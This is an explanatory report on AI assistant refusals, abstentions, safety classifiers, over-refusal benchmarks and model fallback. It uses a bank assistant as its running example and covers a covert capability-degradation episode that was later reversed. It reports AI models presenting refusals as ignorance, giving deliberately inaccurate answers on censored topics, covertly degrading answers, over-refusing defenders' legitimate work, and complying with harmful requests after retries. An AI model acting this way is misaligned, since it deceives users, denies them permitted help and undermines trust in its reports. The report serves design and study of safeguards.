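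Abstaining also didn't make participants think the system's other answers were more accurate. In this experiment they had no reason to, because half of those answers were wrong in every group. The researchers spread the abstentions evenly across the questions instead of using them to replace errors. People might react differently to a system whose abstentions made its remaining answers more reliable, especially if they had to act on those answers.

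Abstention can make some people more receptive to advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when advice seemed useful, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two.

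Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, those with the selective AI accepted its final recommendations 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who always got advice. The other participants accepted 68% of final recommendations from the selective AI and 73% from the AI that always gave advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice was sound in both groups, and the researchers chose at random where the AI abstained, so the benefit for self-described experts came from the experience of selective advice, possibly because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment.

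Clarifying questions please users, but they also lead users to review the assistant's replies less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before recommending anything. These participants were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, against 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted more of the correct replies unchanged (76% against 61%), but also more of the replies that broke one of their stated requirements (52% against 39%). Some of the extra acceptance may be reasonable, because the replies that followed questions matched participants' preferences better.

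People were especially likely to miss errors close to the subject of the question. In one scenario, the user needs a new lock within a week. The assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves, then recommends a lock that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted 60% of replies with errors like this, but only 43% when the error concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. After a clarifying question, the runtime should check the whole request again, since the user is less likely to.

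### Where abstention fails

One way an AI system can fail is by confidently giving a wrong answer, such as an invented time for a payment to clear. Customers will probably rely on that answer because it comes without a hedge.

A system can also say "I don't know" needlessly. In a test that Nahar and colleagues cite, one large Llama model had the lowest rate of invented answers but declined to answer 57% of the questions it should have answered. This failure is harder to notice than an invented answer, because the customer gets nothing that could later prove false. A customer who often gets this response will stop asking or switch to a chatbot that guesses.

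The bank can test whether the assistant guesses or abstains too readily by using pairs of questions, as in AgentAbstain. It could ask when a payment will clear while the assistant has access to the payment's status, then ask again with that access removed. The assistant should answer the first time and abstain the second.

An assistant can also present a refusal as an abstention. If a customer asks which amounts trigger a fraud check, the assistant might reply that it has no information about that. This sounds friendlier than citing a rule, but it is false. The customer may waste an afternoon at a branch looking for someone who knows, and can't object to a rule that nobody has mentioned. If the bank also logs the reply as a gap in the assistant's knowledge, an employee may try to fix it by giving the assistant more documents about fraud checks.

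The phrase "I am unable to answer" is little better, because it could mean either that the assistant does not know or that it is not allowed to say. As with escalations, the runtime should let the assistant announce an abstention only when it has recorded one. The bank can test this by asking for facts that the assistant has in its documents but may not reveal. If the assistant says it does not know them, it is disguising a refusal.

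## Refusing, and refusing too much

The bank can write some of its refusal rules, such as its ban on opening accounts in other people's names, into ordinary code. It can't do the same for a ban on helping with malware, poisons or fraud, because nobody can list every way of asking for that help. For those requests, the runtime depends on the main model's training, a safety classifier, or both, and each sometimes fails.

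### Refusals by the model and by a classifier

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests and penalizing it for declining harmless ones. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, draws on reporting by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel to argue that such refusals will never be fully reliable, because they depend on probabilities. The psychologist Ryan McBain, for instance, repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide, and it usually refused but sometimes answered.

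Some safety classifiers read text, while others, called probes, read the main model's internal activity. Probes take less compute to run, and a developer who finds a problem can adjust them within weeks.

| | Refusal by the model | Refusal by a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The conversation, including the developer's instructions | Requests, replies or the model's internal activity |
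| When it acts | As the model writes, which in an agent may be after it has used a tool | Before any output, or partway through a reply |
| What the user gets | The model's own wording, often with an alternative | Whatever message the developer's app shows |
| How the developer changes it | New instructions or more training | A new threshold or a new classifier |

The main model can take context into account. If the bank's instructions say that the users are fraud analysts, it can explain a scam in more detail. This flexibility also makes the model vulnerable, because a persuasive cover story may trick it into writing malware, whereas a classifier that checks the reply only has to recognize the malware.

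A classifier's verdict can depend on which model would answer. Anthropic sets its safeguards separately for each model and each policy category, based on what the model can do. A strong model can therefore refuse a question that a weaker one answers, so a refusal does not always mean that the information itself is forbidden.

The developer can also trigger a classifier by accident. According to Anthropic's documentation, a common cause of reasoning-extraction refusals is a field called "reasoning" in a form the model must fill in. If the bank added such a field to help its auditors, a customer who asked for a balance could get a refusal. The bank would have to find the field in its own instructions and replace it with a request for a short explanation of the answer, which Anthropic allows.

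Companies combine trained refusals and classifiers, hoping one will catch what the other misses. If each misses 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. The real figure is probably higher because the same unusual wording may get past both. Combining them can also block more harmless requests. If each wrongly refuses 1% of these, together they refuse up to 2%.

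### Refusals that come too late

Retrying after a refusal helps with many models, even though a refusal implies that it won't. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, tested this in December 2026 with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each model on each request five times, as an agent without internet access, and other models graded the results.

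On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, did so in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. The models complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%).

Given five attempts instead of one, models carried out many more of the requests at least once. The average was 28.8% of requests, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash reached 68.3%. If that model had the same 44.2% chance of carrying out any request on each attempt, it would have carried out about 95% of them at least once. Instead, its failures were concentrated in certain requests. It refused nearly a third of the requests all five times and was more likely to carry out the rest. Developers can therefore find many of the weak spots by testing.

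In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking an action. How much this matters depends on the action. If the bank's assistant looks up an exchange rate before it refuses a fraudulent transfer, it has done no harm. If it has already added the fraudster as a payee, the runtime has to undo the change.

Models that used a tool straight away carried out the request in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when they first responded in text. But models may respond in text mainly when a request is obviously wrong, in which case requiring them to write before they act would help less than these figures suggest. A safer measure is for the runtime to hold any tool call that changes something until the call passes the runtime's own checks.

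The test is a preview and leaves out proprietary models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next. It also didn't have people press the models with follow-up questions, so it may understate what a determined user could achieve.

### Testing both kinds of mistake

Arena's test used only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would rank first. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that also penalizes over-refusal. The index uses both harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the first.

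The index uses five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around refusals.

Changing the weight can change which model ranks higher. The figures below are invented, and the score is a weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals.

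| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 |
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 92.0 |
| Permissive | 88% | 99% | 91.7 |

The cautious model scores slightly higher. It lets through only a sixth as many harmful requests but refuses 20 times as many harmless ones. A company with a public chatbot may prefer that tradeoff, while a team of security analysts probably would not, so both should look at the two error rates separately before choosing a model by its score.

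Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their companies' own interfaces, where a classifier can intervene. It ran open-weight models itself without a safety classifier, because someone planning harm could do the same. This is a fair test of what an attacker could get, but it compares complete systems with models alone. A bank that added its own classifier to an open-weight model could get more refusals than the index suggests. Artificial Analysis therefore also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the interface. With open-weight models, trained refusals are the only protection included in the download, and users can remove them.

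The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the grading less controversial but also excludes the requests that cause the most trouble in practice. For example, a biologist who asks how a virus spreads, or an analyst who asks what a piece of malware does, has a legitimate reason to ask for something that could also help an attacker.

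The way a test detects refusals also affects its results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a small public subset of the original benchmark, gives each model 150 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and 150 toxic prompts. A simple program then searches each reply for typical refusal phrases. If a classifier stopped a reply and left it empty, the program would count it as an answer. This would make the system look less safe than it is on toxic prompts and hide over-refusals on harmless ones. The lab keeps the original replies, so other researchers can grade them again with a better method.

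### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

When a classifier screens single requests, false alarms can outnumber real dangers, just as they do when a system looks for violent users. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the classifier catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 109 requests, of which about 100 (92%) are harmless.

A better catch rate would hardly change this. If the classifier caught all 10 dangerous requests, 100 of its 110 flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, because the classifier would then flag only about 10 harmless requests along with the 9 dangerous ones.

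The same classifier would look excellent in a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. It would flag 900 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be right. The two results differ only because dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use. However, the harmless requests in a good test resemble harmful ones, so a classifier will probably make more mistakes on them than on everyday questions about recipes and spreadsheets.

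Refusing 100 harmless requests to stop 9 dangerous ones is worthwhile if letting one dangerous request through does more than about 11 times (100/9) as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Requests for help with a biological weapon easily meet that condition, but requests for help with picking a lock probably do not, since a refusal may leave someone locked out of their own house and a burglar can learn from a video anyway.

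The average also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Of the 10,000 requests, 200 might come from security staff, whose ordinary work involves malware and stolen passwords. If half of the 100 false alarms fell on them, the classifier would wrongly refuse about a quarter of their requests, but only about 0.5% of everyone else's. A company that tracked only the overall rate of 1% would not know why its security staff were unhappy.

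### Who pays for a false alarm

Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger its biology category, just as harmless security work can trigger its cyber harm category. But under its billing rules, a biologist pays for a refusal that arrives before any output, while a security analyst does not.

Anthropic bases the charge on low volumes of false positives, as measured in September 2026. But if few people ask about dangerous biology, that category will produce few false positives even if most of its flags are wrong, as in the example with 109 flagged requests. So the charge does not show that a biologist who gets a refusal probably deserved it.

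When a refusal in any category interrupts a reply, the developer pays for the request and for partial text that the app has to discard. Every refusal also counts toward the limit on how many requests the developer can send. A lab that runs thousands of harmless queries could therefore lose money and request capacity to false positives. Anthropic says it may change which categories it bills for as it continues to measure false positives.

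Refusals harm security teams mainly by delaying them. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that refusals slow defenders down at the worst moment. In the central example, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the response. The staff could switch only because running such models is their job, and most companies would not have been able to.

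Bianco argues more broadly that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can pick an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, or strip the safety training from one. Defenders used to accept the refusals because proprietary models were much more capable, but Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of that gap.

The argument depends on how far ahead the best proprietary models still are. If they are clearly ahead, their refusals deny attackers the best available help, which gives some protection in return for delaying defenders, but the refusals protect very little if the gap has nearly closed. The answer may also vary by task, since a model good enough to write a phishing email may be useless for finding a new flaw in a browser. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often refusals delay investigations, so Bianco's advice to record refusal rates is useful whichever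 side is right.

Bianco also advises security teams to have a backup for when their main model refuses, or to use a model that doesn't refuse at all. A model that never refuses has one less defense against instructions that an attacker may have written into the files investigators give it. A team could reduce this risk by giving such a model only copies of files and no power to change anything. The team should also test its main and backup models on old cases to learn what they refuse before an emergency.

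Refusals also affect which models people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from LMArena (now Arena), a site where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two replies. They fitted a discrete choice model, a statistical method for estimating from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. The analysis covered both whether users make a risky request and which language model they choose, given that the model might refuse.

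Proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares, but they also refused more. Their stricter policies left room for weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that if a regulator made every company follow the same policy, the market could become more concentrated, because the open-source models could no longer compete by refusing less.

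This suggests that a refusal often sends a request elsewhere instead of ending it. The user then gets a weaker reply, which may be enough to prevent harm in some cases but not others. The estimate has limits, because picking the better of two free replies is a much smaller decision than changing subscriptions. The bank's customers can't easily switch to another bank's assistant after one annoying refusal.

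### Whether to explain a refusal

Explaining a refusal tells honest users what to change. A nurse who asks about the fatal dose of a drug, and learns that the system flagged the question as possible self-harm, can reply that the question is about checking a prescription. An explanation also lets users object, so the bank learns of false alarms. Zheng and colleagues found that people also prefer explained refusals to unexplained ones.

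The objection is that an explanation also helps attackers, because they can learn from it what the system detects. If the system showed which sentence triggered its classifier, an attacker could rewrite that sentence and try again.

However, staying silent about what triggered a refusal gives only modest protection. If one sentence in a 16-sentence message triggers the refusal, an attacker can find it in four attempts by halving the message each time. Honest users are likely to give up after one or two, so silence may harm them more than it harms attackers. The extra attempts do help the defender somewhat, because a series of nearly identical refused requests is easy to notice, and charging for refusals makes many attempts expensive.

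A reasonable compromise is to name the rule but not the trigger. The sample explanation in Anthropic's documentation does this, stating only that the request could enable cyber harm. An analyst can recognize a false alarm from that, and an attacker learns nothing they couldn't have guessed. The bank might give even less detail for fraud checks, whose thresholds are secret, and more when the rule is already public.

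The companies' published rules for their models allow this compromise. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline without giving its reasons, as long as it makes clear that it is declining. In the approved reply in OpenAI's example about employees' private data, the assistant likewise states what it won't share.

An explanation also has to be true. When a classifier stops a request, the main model may have no information about why. If the app prompts it to explain the refusal, it will probably produce a plausible guess, and a customer could spend an hour rewording the wrong part of a message. The app should take the reason from the recorded category instead. Even when the main model refuses, its account may be unreliable. Guillaud points out that the reasoning a model displays is also just a series of predicted words.

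### Whose rule it is

A refusal can serve the law, the company that built the model, the business that uses it, or a government that wants to keep a subject quiet, and the wording is often the same. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that the Chinese government has censored.

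When the questions were in Chinese, the models from China refused far more often:

| Model | Origin | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| The five American models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. But a user would not learn from the refusals that a government rule might be involved. ChatGLM, for example, apologized and replied that as an AI assistant it could "only provide objective information", which sounds like a principle of good journalism or a technical limit.

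Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the gap. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between countries. If censored Chinese training text explained the gap, the models from China should have refused much less in English. The gap between countries was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. If it came from the Chinese companies having less money or skill, or customers who wanted something else, their models should have done worse on those topics too. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the rules took effect.

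Government pressure explains this evidence better than the alternatives do, but the evidence is indirect. Pan and Xu emphasize that their comparison can't establish a cause, and one early model is too few to show what the rules changed. Most of the models also date from 2023, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

The models also withheld information by giving inaccurate answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of the inaccurate replies disputed the question or left out the main point, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Unlike a refusal, such an answer doesn't show users that something is missing, so those who believe it have no reason to look further.

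Guillaud warns more generally that the methods used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests work equally well for teaching it to refuse ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules. Making a model better at refusing therefore does not always help users, who also need a way to find out who made the rule behind a refusal.

A runtime could record the rule's owner alongside its category, and the app could show it. The bank's customer would then know whether the law, the bank or the company behind the model forbids a request, and so whom to complain to. The bank can change its own policy on joint accounts, but it can only pass on an objection to the AI company's policy on malware, and a customer who objects to the law has to contact a politician. The label won't help if the rule's owner wants to stay hidden, so outside comparisons like Pan and Xu's are still needed.

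### Ending the conversation

An ordinary refusal applies to one request, and the user can still ask for something else. Ending the conversation is the strongest form of refusal because it also blocks later requests that may be harmless.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) introduced the ability to end conversations in the company's consumer chat apps in August 2025, for rare, extreme cases in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive. According to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude does this only as a last resort after several refusals, or when the user asks it to. The reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept responding. A user can't continue a conversation that Claude has ended, but can start a new one or edit an earlier message.

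That makes sense because Anthropic added the feature mainly for the possible welfare of the model. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but it looks for easy precautions in case it does, and one is letting the model leave a distressing exchange. The user can open a new chat, but that doesn't matter much for this purpose because the exchange has ended.

The feature is much weaker as a safety measure. It stops someone from pressing the model over a long conversation until it complies, but not from starting a new conversation. In Arena's test, each of the five attempts was a separate run, so ending the conversation after each refusal would not have prevented the rise from 15% to 28.8%. To stop repeated attempts, the system would have to count refusals across a user's conversations. But false alarms would then also add up, and a security analyst whose work regularly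 sets off the classifier could lose access altogether.

Wrongly ending a conversation does more damage than wrongly refusing a request. If the bank's assistant ended a chat with an angry customer whose account was frozen, the customer would have to explain the whole complaint again. If the customer had said that they couldn't cope anymore, ending the chat could be dangerous. The assistant should therefore not end a chat only because the customer is angry, and before a chat closes it should show the customer another way to reach a person.

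The runtime also has to keep the conversation separate from any work in progress. If a $9,000 transfer is waiting for the fraud team when the assistant ends the chat, the case should stay open, and the customer should still receive the decision. Otherwise, closing the chat would cancel a legitimate payment for an unrelated reason.

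## Passing a request to a weaker model, openly or silently

Some requests are dangerous only if one of the best models answers them. For example, a weaker model can explain a common scam well enough for most people who ask, but would help an attacker less. Passing these requests to a weaker model is usually more useful than refusing them, as long as the user can see which model answered.

### How a request changes models

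Anthropic lets developers set up fallback so that one request produces one reply, even if several models handle it along the way. For the bank's assistant, the process would go like this:

1. The assistant sends a customer's question about a suspicious text message to Claude Fable 5, with fallback switched on.
2. A safety classifier declines the question and puts it in the cyber harm category.
3. Anthropic's servers pass the same question to another Claude model. By default, Anthropic chooses the model according to the category. The bank can instead name up to three models from a list that Anthropic permits, and the servers try them in order until one accepts.
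4. The bank gets the reply and the name of the model that wrote it. A marker in the reply records which model declined, which one took over, and the category of the refusal.

If every model declines, the bank gets the last one's refusal.

With the default, the bank doesn't have to keep a list of models up to date. But Anthropic can change its recommendations, so the bank might not know in advance which model its customers will get. Naming the models is probably safer, because the bank can test them and set their confidence thresholds before customers use them.

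A classifier can also step in partway through a reply. If the app streams replies, showing the text as the model writes it, the text the customer has already seen stays on the screen and the second model continues from there. Otherwise, the servers drop the unfinished text and the second model starts from the beginning.

After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's servers keep a record of that model for about an hour and send later requests in the conversation straight to it. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves the bank from paying for attempts that would probably fail again, since the flagged message is still in the conversation. The servers store a hash of the conversation instead of its text. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so a later request may go to the first model again at any time.

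These cases look different to the bank's software:

| Case | What the reply contains | Where to find the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Decline before any output | The marker, then the second model's text | The reply's model field |
| Decline partway, streamed | The first model's text, the marker, then the second model's text | The marker, because the stream opened with the first model's name |
| Decline partway, not streamed | The marker, then a fresh reply | The reply's model field |
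| Later turn under sticky routing | The second model's text, with no marker | The reply's model field |

### Where the handoff breaks

Sticky routing can turn an open fallback into one the customer doesn't notice. Suppose the bank's app displays "another model answered this" whenever it finds a marker in a reply. The customer sees the notice after asking about the scam, then asks which of two mortgages would cost less. Sticky routing sends that question to the weaker model too, but the second reply has no marker, so the app displays nothing. The app should check the model's name on every reply.

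If the second model is overloaded, the bank also ends up with a refusal, so it needs enough capacity on that model for all the requests it expects the first to decline. That number is hardest to estimate during a sudden surge, when the capacity matters most. For example, a new scam might lead thousands of customers to paste in the same text message on the same morning, and the classifier might flag every request. Reasoning-extraction refusals have no recommended fallback.

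Fallback doesn't protect against outages either, because only a classifier's decision triggers it. If Claude Fable 5 is overloaded, the bank gets an error even if the second model is idle.

An agent's tools may call other models, and those calls don't inherit the fallback setting, so the developer has to switch it on for each call. The same goes for code that retries a request after an error. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback replies separately and to watch the difference, which would reveal requests that no model answered.

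A handoff halfway through a streamed reply is riskier still if the first model has already requested a tool call. The second model receives only the text written so far, without that request. If the bank's runtime has already acted on a request to send $200, the second model may request the same payment again. The runtime should therefore wait for the reply to end before it sends any money, and discard any tool calls requested before the handoff.

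Even a fallback that works can reduce performance on harmless tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its attempts a classifier triggered a handover to Claude Opus 4.8, which finished the task. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%.

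If Fable 5 had matched Mythos 5 when it kept the task and Opus 4.8 when it handed the task over, it would have scored about 87%. Its actual score was lower, which could be because switching models midway hurts performance, because the classifiers were triggered on harder tasks, or because of chance. Because Anthropic could count the handoffs, readers can see that the score reflects two models working in turn.

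### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request for involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's output to train another), the request went to Opus 4.8, and users of Anthropic's own apps saw a notice. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

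Anthropic treated requests that seemed to concern the development of frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but the runtime would make the model less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic's examples were building the data pipelines for a model's first stage of training, spreading training across many computers, and designing AI chips.

Anthropic disclosed this in the original version of its 319-page system card, which Willison (2026) quotes. The card lists three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model or a small addition to it. With any of these methods, the reply would still be labelled as Fable 5's.

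Anthropic estimated in the card that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives 0.05% and credits *Fortune*. But the *Fortune* report, Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives 0.03%, so the higher figure is probably a mistake. The estimate doesn't cover how much worse the affected answers would be.

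Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the most worrying developers to ignore the ban. It later told reporters that it was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, who might, for example, use Claude to optimize their own AI chips.

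This was silent degradation, even though Anthropic had published the policy. A customer who had read all 319 pages would know that some replies were deliberately worse, but not which ones. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about not helping, but the runtime weakened the model from outside, so Claude may not have been able to tell anyone.

### What researchers objected to

Some critics opposed the restriction itself, so adding a notice would not have met their objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, which would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

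Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones, but asked why it hadn't used one here too. To him, the different treatment made the safeguard look like a way to protect Anthropic's market position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and warned that it would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies.

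Developers couldn't diagnose a bad answer. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, writes that the model may have been confused, the problem may have no solution, or a hidden rule may have taken effect. Each explanation calls for a different response. Ready runs a small travel app and trained some of its search models himself, and he argues that ordinary companies now do work that only AI labs did five years ago. A classifier could easily mistake such a company for an AI lab.

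In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov puts little weight on the 0.03% figure because it measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person. A developer who is wrongly refused can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, but one who wrongly gets a silently weakened answer pays full price for it and may spend days looking for a fault in their own data. Outsiders can't check the estimate either, because they can't see when the safeguard acts.

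Hidden weakening also makes tests of a model unreliable. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect raised this problem in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, citing outside firms that test models for safety and performance. If such a firm tested whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research, it would ask the kind of questions that trigger the safeguard, and would probably conclude that the model is less capable than it is. Anthropic could report that a fifth of the attempts on Terminal-Bench had fallen back, but an outside tester would see only a low score if the safeguard were hidden, with no explanation for it.

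### The reversal

Anthropic gave way late on June 10, the day after the launch, and announced that it would no longer hide the restriction, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal.

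The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

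On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card to describe the new safeguard. The revised card mentions the old safeguard mainly in a section on the model's possible welfare. Anthropic reports there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase the signs of distress. The failures suggest that it is hard to weaken a model in one subject without side effects users might notice.

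Visible safeguards produced many false alarms. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a reply from Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals reports that a disease researcher triggered the biology classifier by typing "Hello". But people could see these mistakes and complain. The protein question worked normally by the time Understanding AI published its article. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology fallbacks by about 85% in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

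### Whether hiding a safeguard can be justified

The best argument for hiding a safeguard is that attackers can use a visible one, like an explained refusal, to find wording that gets through. To withstand these attempts, the classifier behind a visible safeguard has to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that the company deliberately sets to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

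A hidden safeguard needs less of this margin, because attackers can't tell from it when to try again. Even thezvi, who thinks the hidden safeguard was a serious mistake, accepts that it interfered least with what users received. If it affected 0.03% of requests, a visible safeguard with ten times as many triggers would send another 2,700 requests in every million to a weaker model.

But the secrecy probably works least well against the people it is meant for. A rival lab can run code that Claude writes, measure its speed, and compare it with code from another model or account. If the results are consistently worse in one subject, the lab will suspect the reason. A student or a small company usually has neither the time nor the expertise to do this, so they are more likely to trust the weakened answer.

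Secrecy also harms users whom the safeguard never affects. Suppose that a million requests include 20,000 about building AI models, and that the model answers 5% of those badly for ordinary reasons. That makes 1,000 bad answers, against at most 300 that the safeguard has weakened. A bad answer is therefore usually the result of the model's limits or the prompt, but the developer who gets it can never rule out sabotage. thezvi similarly argues that if the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but people worry about it in 3%, the worry does more damage than a visible fallback in 0.3% would.

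Suspicion persisted after the safeguards were removed. In late November 2026, more than five months after the reversal, Anthropic again had to deny that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' work. According to Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, the company repeated that it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June and attributed some of the recent complaints to an overcautious model. That explanation may well be right, but users can't easily check it, and they know that Anthropic once chose not to tell them about its safeguards.

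The visible version therefore seems better, even with many more false alarms. Someone whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets a strong model and knows to try elsewhere if the answer isn't good enough. A hidden safeguard could be better if it prevented a catastrophe that a visible one could not, but Anthropic was unsure how severe the risk from faster AI development was.

Anthropic could also make probing harder without deceiving anyone. thezvi suggests removing suspected offenders from Fable 5, banning their accounts, or giving access only to approved users. Another option is to limit how many flagged requests an account can make in a day, which would slow an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts but hardly affect a developer who triggers the classifier twice. Delaying the notice by a day would slow attackers too, but an honest user might build something on the weakened answer before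 the notice arrived.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI had faced a milder version of the same complaint nine months earlier, in September 2025, when it began testing a system in ChatGPT that moves messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* links the change to incidents in which some ChatGPT models validated users' delusions, and to a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage boy who had talked to ChatGPT for months.

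Switching a request to a second model this way isn't strictly a fallback, because no model has declined the request. OpenAI also didn't see the second model as weaker, and often used GPT-5-thinking, which it considered its best model for such conversations. But many affected users had deliberately chosen the older GPT-4o and did not want the replacement.

According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an OpenAI blog post of September 2 mentioned routing for people in "acute distress". On September 27, users found that ChatGPT was sending messages to a model that OpenAI had not documented. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder notes that Turley's description covered any sensitive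 or emotional topic, which is much broader than acute distress.

Naming the model only on request is a weak form of notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. It is still better than Anthropic's hidden safeguard, since a suspicious user could get an answer.

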